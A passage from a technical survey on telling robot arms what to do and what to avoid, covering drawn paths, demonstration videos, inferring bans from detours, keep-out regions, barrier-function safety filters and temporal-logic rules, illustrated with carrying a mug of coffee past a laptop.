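where a smaller $\sigma$ gives a stronger pull. The desired paths in the experiments came from a motion planner or a video of a hand, but a drawn line would work the same way once the system had its depth.

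A simplified version of the laptop example shows why a pull isn't a guarantee. Suppose the policy prefers to cross at 12 cm on the plan, the user's line is at 30 cm, and both preferences grow with squared distance. If the line's pull is $w$ times as strong as the policy's, the robot settles at

$$y = \frac{12 + 30w}{1 + w} .$$

If the pull toward the drawn line is as strong as the policy's, the robot crosses at 21 cm. The laptop's edge is at 20 cm and the mug is 8 cm wide, so 3 cm of the mug would still be over the laptop. The pull has to be more than twice as strong as the policy's for the mug to clear the edge. Even at nine times the strength, the robot crosses at 28.2 cm, slightly inside the line.

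Nobody knows the strength of a real policy's preference in advance, so someone has to tune $\lambda$ by hand. Song and colleagues found that stronger guidance made runs safer, but too much interfered with the task. They state that their soft guidance gives no strict guarantee of success. Their largest reported safety improvement raised the share of runs without a collision from 7% to 81%, so about one run in five still had a collision.

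The results also depend on which part of the arm the cost covers. When the simulated robot had to turn a sink's spout, it avoided collisions in 8% of runs without guidance, 14% with the cost applied only to the gripper, and 62% with the cost applied to five points on the robot. It succeeded at the task in 84% of runs with the gripper alone and 66% with all five points. A line drawn for the gripper gives the same incomplete protection against collisions.

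Another method leaves the policy's movements unchanged and chooses among them. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), the policy proposes five action chunks, and the system picks the one that best fits a path drawn by a VLM. The system can't choose a detour that the policy never proposes. If each proposal independently had a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the laptop, at least one of the five would avoid it only 41% of the time.

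### Losing track of the line

These methods assume that the system has read the line correctly, which is risky if a VLM has to read it from an image. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked six VLMs to follow a wire and list the coloured dots along it. None of the wires crossed or overlapped. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the complete sequence for 76.7% of wires, GPT-5.4 for 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 12.5%. In 40% to 54% of the errors, the model started on the right wire and then jumped to a neighbouring one.

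In a second test, the models had to follow a single spiral. As its turns got closer together, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, but most of the other models gained little. Explicit instructions for tracing a line didn't help the models much. Newer models may do better.

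A single bright line on a photograph of a desk is an easier case because there are few other lines to confuse it with. Confusion is more likely if the laptop's cable runs alongside it or if the route doubles back close to itself. These tests also required written answers, so they don't show how often a robot policy trained on drawn lines would lose its place along the line. RT-Trajectory's colours may help prevent this because they mark the order of the points. GT-VLA redraws the remaining route from the gripper's current position, so its policy mainly needs to detect which way the line goes next.

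The problem is avoidable when the user draws on a screen. The drawing program already has the points in order, and it can pass their coordinates to the robot instead of having a VLM recover them from the picture.

### Drawing a detour round the laptop

A user who draws the detour can reasonably expect the robot to start in the right direction, and often to go round the intended side, as Norelius and colleagues' drone usually did when it completed a flight. But the user can't rely on the robot keeping the 10 cm of clearance in the drawing, because RT-Trajectory may cut the corner and still complete the task.

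With ReV, the user could require the gripper to pass through the middle of the detour, at $(30, 30)$. Even with the 5 cm tolerance and the mug's 4 cm radius, the mug would clear the laptop by at least 1 cm there. But a straight route from the mug's starting place to that point crosses the laptop's corner. Required points at both bends, $(10, 30)$ and $(50, 30)$, would be better, though Ma and colleagues haven't tested ReV with two.

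With RoboPrompt, the user could watch the mug and draw again whenever it drifted towards the laptop, provided they noticed in time. Rehearsing the trip with an empty mug could help an OmniGuide user find a suitable guidance strength, but that setting might fail once the laptop or the coaster moved.

None of these methods makes a drawn detour safe enough for carrying a full mug past an expensive laptop. The user should move the laptop first, or use a system that lets them mark the space above it as a keep-out region, which neither the robot nor anything it carries may enter.

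## What does a demonstration video add, and what can it not say?

The user could film themselves carrying the mug round the laptop instead of drawing the detour. A video shows the order of the steps, the route, the grasp, the speed and any tool the person used, which a photograph of the finished desk leaves out. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drawing task, where the finished picture doesn't show the order or direction of the strokes.

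Suppose the user records a ten-second video of the mug job. They push the pen aside, pick up the mug by its handle, carry it level round the far side of the laptop, pause halfway, and put it down with the handle pointing right. They meant to keep the mug level and away from the laptop, but they held the handle out of habit and paused because somebody spoke. The video doesn't show which of these actions were intentional. If the order, route, grasp, speed and tool could each be intended or accidental, the video has $2^5 = 32$ possible readings.

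The robot's surroundings rule out some of these readings. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of imitation by how far the robot's scene differs from the one in the video. In the paper's example, a person steeps a tea bag that was lying on the right.

| Robot's scene | What it can still copy |
|---|---|
| Same objects in the same places | The motion |
| Tea bag in front instead of on the right | The final state of each object |
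| Loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag | The task, making tea |
| Only matcha powder | The purpose, by mixing instead of steeping |

Four policies, fine-tuned with ten demonstrations per task, averaged 42%, 42%, 39% and 29% success at these levels on real robots. They coped with a new layout or a similar object, but often failed when they had to use a different kind of object in a different way.

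These levels describe how much the robot can copy, which may be more than the user wants. If nothing on the desk has moved, the robot could reproduce the whole demonstration, including the pause.

### Policies that take the whole clip

The BC-Z system (2021) trained on about 18,700 clips of people and 25,900 robot recordings, and linked the videos to language. A phrase like "put the mug on the coaster" doesn't specify a route, so this link probably emphasises what to do over how to do it. Vid2Robot (2024) instead used cross-attention, which lets a policy draw on different parts of the video depending on what the robot's camera shows. Its lead author, Jain, describes the aim in *Lowering Barriers to Human-Robot Communication* (2025) as extracting the meaning of the task from a single video.

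A policy can do well in training while hardly using the video, because the scene often makes the task obvious. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Entangle* by training one version of their policy without videos. In simulation, the version trained without videos put bread in a basket in 92.7% of trials, compared with 90.3% for the version trained with them. But it stacked three blocks in only 2.3% of trials, compared with 70.3%.

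The choice of training pairs also determines what a policy learns from a video. *Zero-WAM* (2026) pairs each robot recording with a generated clip of a person doing the same task, possibly from another viewpoint and with the objects in other places. According to the paper, this makes the model learn the task instead of copying the motion. The method works well for simple tasks. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, *Zero-WAM* put an empty cup on a coaster in 84.9% of trials, compared with 74.3% for *Entangle*. But Huang, Li and colleagues warn that training that treats two runs as equivalent because they end the same way can discard information about a route or a way of touching the object that the user cares about.

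To preserve the route, Xiang and colleagues built pairs that match moment by moment. For about 5,300 of them, people watched a robot recording and acted it out in time with the robot. For another 16,000, a video generator replaced the robot's arms with human ones. The researchers also penalised the policy for drifting towards other runs of the same task. If $\hat{A}$ is the predicted movement, $A$ the one that matches the video, and $A_j$ all the runs of that task in the training batch, including $A$, the penalty is

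$$-\log \frac{e^{-d(\hat{A}, A)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d(\hat{A}, A_j)/\tau}} ,$$

where $d$ is the average squared distance and $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty responds. Suppose one run passes an obstacle 1 unit to the left and another passes 1 unit to the right, with $\tau = 1$. A prediction through the middle is equally far from both, and the penalty is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the video shows the left-hand route and the prediction follows it, the distances are 0 and 4, and the penalty falls to 0.02.

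In one real-robot task, the robot had to get past an obstacle by going through the opening shown in the video. The full system scored 62 out of 100. Without the penalty, the robot tended to take an average path and hit the obstacle, and the score was 20. Each score comes from ten trials, but the scores are valuable because they include whether the robot followed the demonstrated procedure. The policy could pick up the intended order and destination with 10% to 25% of the training data, but it needed 50% to 100% to follow the route.

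A policy that follows a video closely also copies things it shouldn't. In one test, a person wiped the back of a picture frame and then withdrew both hands. The robot withdrew its arms the same way and snagged the frame on a gripper. In another, the robot saw a video of someone passing a pen from one hand to the other, and it mimed the whole handover even though its own table was empty.

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem, that people and robots work at different speeds. Its system estimates how far the robot has got in the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot's cameras should show next, and works out the movements that would produce that view. With one human video per task, it averaged 62% success on tasks that needed new skills, 43 percentage points more than the better of two earlier methods, one of which was a rebuilt Vid2Robot. Matching by progress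 lets a slow robot follow a fast person, but it discards the person's pace, which matters if they moved slowly to avoid spilling coffee.

### Turning the video into words

A VLM could also describe the video in writing, and the robot could follow the description. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same vision-language-action model, $\pi_{0.5}$. The simulated robot opened a lid in 93% of trials when given evenly spaced frames from the video, but in only 20% when given a small VLM's written instructions. No method in the study got above 12% on stacking three cups.

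The VLM may have misread the videos. Zhou and colleagues used hand-checked captions that described the layout and each arm's movements. With those captions, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 73% of simulated trials on familiar tasks, compared with 81% for the best policy that used video. On unfamiliar tasks without further training, no policy in their simulations succeeded in more than 13% of trials with either captions or video.

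Huang, Li and colleagues cite a laundry study in which language was more reliable than demonstrations, and some policies given a demonstration made the wrong fold. A short label is enough when the robot can already make each fold and the instruction only has to specify which one.

### What survives when the video becomes moving points

Some systems reduce the video to the movement of tracked points on the objects before passing it to the policy. *Track2Act* (2024) predicts such tracks from internet videos. *Flow as the Cross-Domain Manipulation Interface* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Im2Flow2Act, which tracks only points on the manipulated object and leaves out the hand and the background. It can generate the tracks from a written task or take them from one human video. Using generated tracks, a policy trained only in simulation averaged 81% success on four real tasks: picking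 and placing, pouring, opening a drawer and folding cloth.

When a mug tilts, points on its rim and base move differently, so object tracks can show the tilt, while a line drawn for the gripper can't. But the tracks don't show whether the person held the mug by its handle or its rim.

ORION keeps more about the hand. Zhu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-based Manipulation from Single Human Video with Open-World Object Graphs*, give a mug on a coaster as an example of the goals it can handle. It processes a video with depth information in four steps:

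1. It finds and tracks the objects that the user has listed in words.
2. It picks out moments when their motion changes suddenly, such as when a hand lifts the mug.
3. At each of those moments, it records which objects are touching, where the hand is and whether its grip is closed.
4. It stores the paths of points on the objects between those moments.

The list of objects partly resolves ambiguities in the video. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of an object's colour, which may or may not matter to the task. If it does, the user can write "small red block" instead of "small block".

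When the robot repeats the task, ORION fits the stored path between the object's new start and its new destination. It keeps the path's direction and curvature but not its size, which could defeat the purpose of a detour. Suppose the mug starts 60 cm from the coaster in the video, and the person swings 30 cm out to pass a laptop whose far edge is 20 cm out. Later, with the laptop in the same place, the mug starts only 40 cm from the coaster. If ORION shrinks the path equally in all directions, the detour reaches only

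$$30 \times \frac{40}{60} = 20 \text{ cm},$$

and half the mug passes over the laptop. Listing the laptop wouldn't fix this, because ORION positions the path using only the moving object and the object it is moving towards.

### What survives when the video becomes a gripper trace

RT-Trajectory can take its line from a video of a person's hand instead of from a drawing. Gu and colleagues recorded 18 first-person clips of people picking things up and four of people folding a towel. A hand-tracking program found 21 landmarks on the hand in each frame. The researchers used two landmarks on the thumb and two on the index finger to represent the gripper's two fingers. They used a depth map to place these points in 3D. The program didn't detect when the hand grasped or released the object, so the researchers marked those frames manually.

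The comparison with an exact controller showed that the policy can make good use of these shaky traces, but its success rates don't measure whether it followed the person's route.

The trace records the hand's route and when it grasps and releases. Like a drawn line, it leaves out rotation, even if the person in the video kept the mug level. Traces also seem to contain too little information about the grasp. Gu, Gupta and colleagues tested Point Policy, which learns from tracked points on human hands and objects. It did well at pushing a cube and closing a drawer but badly at three tasks that needed a precise grasp.

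### A hand is not a gripper

A person might put three fingers through the mug's handle, which a gripper with two flat jaws can't do. The robot's best alternative depends on why the person used the handle. If it was because the mug was hot, the robot can use any secure grasp, but if the person wanted to keep their fingers off the rim, the robot should avoid the rim too.

The systems above deal with the difference in several ways. Im2Flow2Act removes the hand, RT-Trajectory reduces it to a thumb and one finger, and ORION uses the distance between the fingertips to decide whether the gripper should be open or closed. HOST predicts what the robot's own cameras should show.

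Another approach replaces the person in the video with a robot. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions* (2026) uses the edited videos to train a network to predict where the gripper will go next in the image. The actions still come from real robot demonstrations. Editing the video makes it look as if a robot did the task, but it doesn't reveal how hard the person squeezed.

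### When a detour is evidence of a ban

People usually take a reasonably short route, so a long one suggests a reason. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method for inferring bans. They assume that, with no hidden bans, a person takes the path $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z} ,$$

where $R$ is a reward, such as a penalty for length, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A ban makes some paths impossible. If those paths had a total probability of $m$, each remaining path becomes $1/(1-m)$ times as likely. The method therefore looks for the ban that removes the most probability without ruling out any path that a demonstrator took.

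Suppose a person can carry the mug 60 cm straight over the laptop or take a 103 cm detour around it, and the reward falls by one point for every 20 cm travelled. With no ban on passing over the laptop, the person would take the detour about 10% of the time. With the ban, they would always take it. A video of the detour is therefore about ten times as likely with the ban as without it, and two independent videos are nearly 100 times as likely.

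Now suppose the laptop is at the back of the desk. The straight path misses it, and a path over it would be 160 cm long. Without a ban, the person would take the straight path 99.3% of the time, and a ban would raise this only to 100%, so seeing them take it is practically no evidence of a ban. Similarly, in one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the goal was to the right of the start, and the method didn't detect a ban on moving diagonally up and left because that move would have been rare even without the ban.

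For the same reason, a video gives no evidence about a vase that is nowhere near a sensible route.

How strongly a detour suggests a ban depends on how much the person minds a longer route. If the reward falls by one point per 100 cm instead of per 20 cm, they would take the detour 39% of the time without a ban, and a ban makes it only about 2.5 times as likely.

The method also needs a limited set of candidate bans. If any ban is allowed, the best explanation is always that everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering small bans, such as one square of the floor, and adding them one at a time until another ban barely improves the explanation. They tested this on 16 people walking round an obstacle. The method found the obstacle in the middle of the room but also marked three free squares as banned.

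A ban on squares of the desk would not move with the laptop. The method can also consider bans on features, so a designer could include "above a laptop" as a candidate. But the method infers a ban only if every demonstration respects it. If the user once carries an empty mug over the laptop, and the system doesn't record that the mug was empty, the method rejects the ban.

Later versions relax some of the other assumptions. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous motion, which a robot arm needs. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) allows for uncertain outcomes and estimates how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. That estimate could help with the coffee task, since a cautious person leaves more room round the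 laptop than the user requires.

### Filming the job a second time

A second video can show what the person does when the supposed reason for their action is absent. In their walking experiment, Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing the space without the obstacle and learned the reward from those walks, so they didn't have to guess how much people minded a longer route.

For the mug, the first video shows the user going round the far side of the laptop. The table gives some possible second videos.

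| Change before the second video | What the user does | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop taken away | Goes straight | The laptop caused the detour |
| Laptop taken away | Makes the same detour | Habit, or another reason |
| Notebook in place of the laptop | Goes straight over it | The detour was specific to the laptop |
| Mug emptied | Goes over the laptop | The coffee was the problem |
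| None | Goes round the near side | Either side will do |

Preference-conditioned language-guided abstraction uses the first kind of contrast when it prompts a language model to explain why two demonstrations differ. The contrast in *Entangle* instead trains the policy to follow the particular run in the video. The robot therefore copies the user's route more faithfully, but the training doesn't determine whether the user cared about that route.

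Variation in the user's actions is also informative when nothing on the desk changes. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) gives a model several short videos and tells it they all show the same behaviour. If the user holds the mug by the handle in one video and by the body in another, the handle is optional. A consistent grasp is weaker evidence that the grasp matters, because a right-handed person may use the same one every time without caring about it.

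The most useful second video would have the mug's direct route blocked by objects the user hasn't mentioned. The user would probably carry the mug around the vase or stop, but might just push the pen aside. But to set up that video, the user has to think of the vase first, and it would then be quicker to tell the robot not to touch it.

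## How can a user say what must not happen?

Neither a goal image nor a drawn route can show what the robot must not do. A goal image leaves out the route, and a drawn line shows one acceptable route without ruling out others, so a robot that drifts off the line can't distinguish a harmless shortcut from one that crosses a laptop.

A picture of failure wouldn't help much either. If the user photographed the mug 20 cm above the keyboard and crossed the photo out, the robot would have one example of a bad position and would have to guess whether 40 cm was also bad.

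A ban covers a whole set of states, at every moment. If $Z$ is that set, a path $(s_0, \dots, s_T)$ is acceptable only if

$$s_t \notin Z \quad\text{for every } t .$$

$Z$ contains every state in which the mug is inside a keep-out region above the laptop. A robot can sometimes infer such a region from a demonstrator's detours, but having the user state it is more reliable.

### Borders on the floor and rules in words

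This problem is easiest for robots that drive on a floor, because a line is enough to close off an area. In *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (Sprute, Rasch and colleagues, 2017), people marked such lines with visual markers. In *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017), people drew them with a laser pointer, and the time this took grew in proportion to the border's length. The same three researchers then tried an augmented-reality tablet app in *Virtual Borders* (2017). Fifteen non-experts drew borders with the app about as accurately as with the markers or the laser pointer, and much faster. The robot changed its routes to respect the borders.

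A robot arm also moves up and down, so its keep-out region needs a height. Several systems use a language model or a VLM to work out the region from words. *VoxPoser* (2023) describes a language model that writes code to fill in 3D grids over the workspace. One grid marks where to go and another marks what to avoid, while others hold the gripper's rotation and speed.

In *GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a VLM splits the task into stages, writes constraints for each, and turns each constraint into a small program that returns 0 if the constraint holds and larger numbers for worse violations. Following ReKep, an earlier system that expressed constraints through key points on objects, *GeoManip* distinguishes sub-goal constraints, which have to hold only at the end of a stage, from path constraints, which have to hold throughout it. For example, "the mug is above the coaster" would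 be a sub-goal constraint, and "the mug is not above the laptop" a path constraint. VG-Steer has only sub-goal constraints.

GeoManip's planned path can still violate its constraints. The system finds the gripper's final pose, places several control points between there and the start, and adjusts each one to reduce the cost. If the control points were 20 cm apart, a phone 8 cm wide could lie between two of them. The optimisation also penalises large movements, so the path may include a small violation rather than a long detour.

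In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address a task almost identical to the mug job. They give a language model a list of the objects in the scene and the object the robot is carrying. For a cup of water and a laptop, the model returns three restrictions: never go above the laptop, be cautious near it, and limit rotation. The robot may carry a dry sponge over the laptop. Because the ban depends on the load, the empty gripper can come straight back over the laptop once the mug is on its coaster.

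### From a mark on an image to a volume

The user could also circle the laptop on the camera image. The simplest rule is to keep the mug outside the circle in the image, but this fails because, as with a drawn line, a position in the image doesn't determine depth. A mug held high above the laptop can appear outside the circle, and one that hasn't reached the laptop yet can appear inside it.

A depth camera solves part of the problem by turning each marked pixel into a point on a surface. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, use this in AEGIS, a system for stopping an arm from hitting things:

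1. A VLM names the obstacle most likely to be in the way.
2. A detector draws a box round it in the image.
3. Depth readings turn the pixels in the box into 3D points, and a second sensor adds points from behind.
4. The system discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, as likely errors, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
5. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains those points.

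Each step can go wrong. The VLM may name the wrong object, or the detector may box the wrong one. Step 4 can also remove real edges. If the points are spread evenly over a round tray 30 cm across, discarding the outer 20% removes a 1.6 cm band around the rim. An ellipsoid also fits an open laptop poorly because it fills the empty space between the keyboard and screen. Brunke and colleagues fit a separate shape to each part.

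The bigger problem is that the ellipsoid covers the laptop but not the air above it, where a spill would start. To represent "above", Brunke and colleagues copy the laptop's points to a height beyond the robot's reach and fit a shape around both sets, which closes off the whole column of air over the laptop.

That column can be too large. If a shelf covers the laptop, carrying coffee above the shelf is fairly safe. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, handle this with a graded risk that depends on how far a point is from the laptop through open space. For ordinary levels of risk, it is roughly proportional to

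$$w\,\frac{d_{\text{straight}}}{d_{\text{open}}}\; e^{-d_{\text{open}}^2 / 2\sigma^2} ,$$

where $w$ is a model's rating of how bad it is to hold this object on that side of the laptop, $d_{\text{straight}}$ is the straight-line distance, $d_{\text{open}}$ is the length of the shortest route around obstacles, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the risk fades. Suppose the mug is 20 cm above the laptop and $\sigma$ is 20 cm. If a shelf lengthens the open route to 60 cm, the risk falls by a factor of about 160.

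When there is no shelf, the same formula gives a risk about 55 times lower if the mug is raised from 20 cm to 60 cm above the laptop, even though coffee can fall on the laptop just as easily from that height. The method compensates by giving a far higher penalty to pairs that the model rates as nearly forbidden, so a user should check that coffee and laptops get that rating.

### Slowing down before the border

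A control barrier function turns a keep-out region into a speed limit that tightens near the border. If $h$ is the gripper's distance from the region, the rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gripper may close the gap. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a gripper 5 cm from the region may approach at no more than 10 cm/s. At 1 cm the limit is 2 cm/s, and at the border it is zero. The rule doesn't restrict movement away from the region or along its edge.

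A safety filter applies this rule between the policy and the motors. At every step, it replaces the policy's action with the closest one that obeys the rule:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h .$$

Suppose the gripper is 5 cm from the region and the policy's action would move it at 30 cm/s towards the region and 20 cm/s along its edge. The filter reduces the speed towards the region to 10 cm/s and leaves the speed along the edge unchanged. Brunke and colleagues also use $\alpha$ to set how cautious the robot is, since a smaller value makes it approach more slowly.

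The distance has to allow for whatever the robot is holding. If a mug sticks out 6 cm from the gripper's reference point, the region has to be 6 cm larger on every side. On a crowded desk, that margin could close the only gap.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) avoids a blanket margin by treating the held object as part of the arm. When the gripper closes, the system covers a box around the object with points and applies the barrier rule to each one, as it does for points on the arm. In simulation, the robot avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs with the extra points and 76.7% without them.

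A barrier function's mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot has the region's exact position and can always find an action that obeys the rule. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) explain in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* where their filter does not meet these conditions. The filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks a moving object by camera. It updates the object's position every fifth control step, or four times a second, so an object moving at 5 cm/s travels 1.25 cm between updates. If no action satisfies the rule, the filter lets the policy's original action through, even though the robot may most need to stop at that moment.

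They also measured how position errors affected the filter. It kept 72.6% of its benefit when the region was 5 cm out of place, but only 27.6% when the object moved 5 cm and the region did not. Someone who nudges the laptop after the robot has located it could therefore undo most of the protection.

### Penalties and hard limits

A filter corrects actions after the policy has produced them. The alternative is to build the ban into motion generation, either as a penalty, like OmniGuide's, or as a hard limit. *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) compares penalties with hard limits in flow-matching models, which, like diffusion models, turn random noise into a motion step by step.

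Guidance methods penalise entering an obstacle, which makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Projection methods move the unfinished motion to the nearest permitted one, either after every step or only after the later ones, so they restrict rough drafts that the robot would never carry out. HardFlow applies the limits only to the finished motion. At each step it predicts the finished motion, finds a small correction that makes the prediction satisfy every limit, and steers towards the corrected version.

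In one test, a simulated arm had to weave around six pillars and new obstacles that blocked many of the routes in its training data. In the other, a ball had to cross a maze with two added obstacles. Each method had 50 trials per test.

| Method | Arm: safe trials | Maze: safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6% | 2% |
| Penalty (gradient guidance) | 18% | 88% |
| Penalty (OC-Flow) | 14% | 4% |
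| Projection after every step | 46% | 22% |
| Projection in later steps only | 76% | 30% |
| HardFlow | 100% | 100% |

The hard limit didn't slow the arm. In safe trials, the arm reached its target in an average of 52.5 steps with HardFlow and 61.7 with gradient guidance. Gradient guidance's results ranged from 18% to 88%, so a user could test a penalty on one desk and wrongly trust it on another.

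Fifty trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. The hard limits also applied only to the obstacle positions the method received. If a robot's map puts the laptop 3 cm too far left, even a perfect solver will keep the mug away from the mapped position rather than the real one.

### What a safety filter costs in task success

Since late 2025, several groups have added barrier filters to VLAs. These filters override the policy, yet their effect on task success has ranged from a clear gain to near-total failure.

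*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covers the most severe case, testing a real arm with an obstacle always on the direct route. The table compares its results with those of the three filters above. All figures are for $\pi_{0.5}$, and the arrows go from the unfiltered policy's results to the filtered policy's.

| System | Test | Runs without a collision | Task success |
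|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Simulation, still obstacles | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| VLPSA | Simulation, still obstacles | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Five-ellipsoid filter | Simulation, mostly moving obstacles | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Filter with ordinary training | Real arm, sponge into basket | 0% → 100% | 30% → 5% |
| Filter with varied demonstrations | Real arm, sponge into basket | 0% → 100% | 30% → 65–75% |

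Filtering can raise success because collisions can ruin tasks. Hu and colleagues saw the unfiltered arm knock over obstacles, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. But on their longest tasks, the AEGIS filter lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. They observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, where the policy behaves erratically.

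Huang and colleagues found the same fault and reduced it by changing the training data. Without a filter, the policy hit the obstacle in every run, including the 30% in which it completed the task. With the filter, it avoided the obstacle but rarely recovered from the detour. The researchers then replaced most of the standard demonstrations with the same number of varied ones, some of which curved or swung sideways. Success rose to 65%, even though the varied demonstrations showed no blocked paths, and to 75% with demonstrations of going over or round an obstacle. The filter was still necessary. Without it, the retrained policies avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of runs, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

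A filter also changes how robots fail. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with still obstacles, the share of runs in which the robot avoided forbidden contact but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. With a mug of coffee beside a laptop, an unfinished task is better than a collision. A filter doesn't plan, so if the policy keeps steering straight at the forbidden region, the arm may hover at the border. Wilkinson and colleagues saw such failures when the robot needed a longer plan to get round the region.

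Protecting the wrong object is more worrying because the filter appears to be working. In 6 of 624 runs, the VLM in Agarwal and Raghunathan's system gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected the wrong object. Showing the user the protected region on the camera image before the robot moves would catch many such mistakes. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) instead uses the policy's own attention to guide the filter.

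*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier rule while the VLA generates an action, rather than using a filter to change the finished action.

The filters in the table prevent collisions. A ban on the space above a laptop would probably hinder the policy more than they do, because it could no longer avoid the laptop by lifting the mug over it.

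### "Always" and "not before"

Some bans depend on time or order, and temporal logic can state these precisely. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-TL-Action*, use a version with these operators, each of which can also have a time window:

- $G\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is always true.
- $F\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at some point.
- $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_1$ stays true until $\varphi_2$ becomes true.

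Part of the mug job then becomes

$$F\,\text{on(mug, coaster)} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\,\text{over(mug, laptop)} .$$

A program can score a path against such a formula. For "always", the score is the worst value along the path. If the mug's clearance from the keep-out region is 12 cm, then −1 cm, then 8 cm, the score is −1 and the path fails. The average clearance is still 6.3 cm, so a score that averages over the path can miss a brief violation.

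"Not before" is easy to get wrong. Suppose the user says, "Don't carry the mug over the laptop before the lid is closed." The obvious translation is

$$\neg\,\text{over(mug, laptop)}\;\,U\;\,\text{closed(laptop)} .$$

$U$ requires the lid to close at some point, so a robot that leaves the laptop open and carries the mug around it violates the formula, even though the user would be happy with that. The correct version adds "or the mug never goes over the laptop". Few users would write formulas themselves, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboGuard, in which a language model translates plain-language safety rules into temporal logic. It would be hard for a user to notice if the translation added an unwanted requirement.

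Producing a path that satisfies the formula is harder. Liu and colleagues trained a model to generate whole paths from camera images and a formula that names the objects but doesn't give their positions. On 128 simulated arm tasks, a single generated path satisfied the formula in only 3.39% of cases. When the model generated 1,024 paths per task, at least one satisfied the formula in 67.45% of tasks. A version given the objects' exact positions scored 4.69% with one path and 59.11% with 1,024, so poor vision doesn't explain the low success of single paths.

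The researchers used the simulator's exact geometry to check which paths were correct. A real robot would need its own checker, and even a good one could let bad paths through when there are so many candidates. If nearly all of the 1,024 paths are wrong and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about ten bad paths get through.

### Bans without a place

"Don't spill" doesn't close off any part of space, so somebody has to translate it into quantities the robot can measure. For a full mug, these are mainly tilt and acceleration. Suppose the mug is 8 cm across and the coffee is 1 cm below the rim. The coffee reaches the rim when the mug tilts by the angle $\theta$ for which

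$$\tan\theta = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad \theta \approx 14^\circ .$$

Sideways acceleration $a$ tilts the surface of the coffee in the same way, with $\tan\theta = a/g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². A level mug therefore spills at about 2.5 m/s², and sloshing can make it spill at a lower acceleration. Brunke and colleagues' system restricts the rotation of a cup of water, which guards against tilting but not against a sudden stop.

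To set these limits, the robot needs to know how full the mug is. A camera looking down into the mug can show this, but one at the side can't see through china. A force sensor in the wrist can weigh the mug, since 300 ml of coffee adds about 3 newtons. The robot also needs the mug's size, because weight alone doesn't show how close the coffee is to the rim. A camera that spots a puddle can help stop the robot, but by then the robot has already broken the ban.

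"Don't press hard" is a limit on force, which cameras barely show. The robot needs force sensors in its wrist or fingers, or an estimate from the effort of its motors. The barrier rule still works if $h$ is the remaining allowance, $F_{\max} - F$. If the surface behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, pressing at speed $v$ raises the force by $kv$ per second, so the rule becomes

$$k v \le \alpha\,(F_{\max} - F) .$$

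With a force limit of 5 newtons, a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and $\alpha = 2$ per second, the gripper may be moving at no more than 1 cm/s when it first touches the surface. On a surface ten times as stiff, the maximum speed is 1 mm/s. A force sensor reads zero until contact, so the robot needs a camera or depth sensor to slow down in time.

The user also has to say what "hard" means. Five newtons may be fine for a china mug but too much for a paper cup, and few people can judge a force in newtons. A VLM could suggest a limit for each object, and the user could test it by having the robot press that hard on their hand or a kitchen scale.

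Some bans can't be written as a usable formula. A filter can instead learn to recognise bad outcomes in a world model's predictions. Wilkinson and colleagues note that such filters can enforce these constraints, but that their protection depends on the world model's accuracy. If the model's training data included no sloshing coffee, it may not predict a spill.

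## What is gained by combining words, pictures and drawings?

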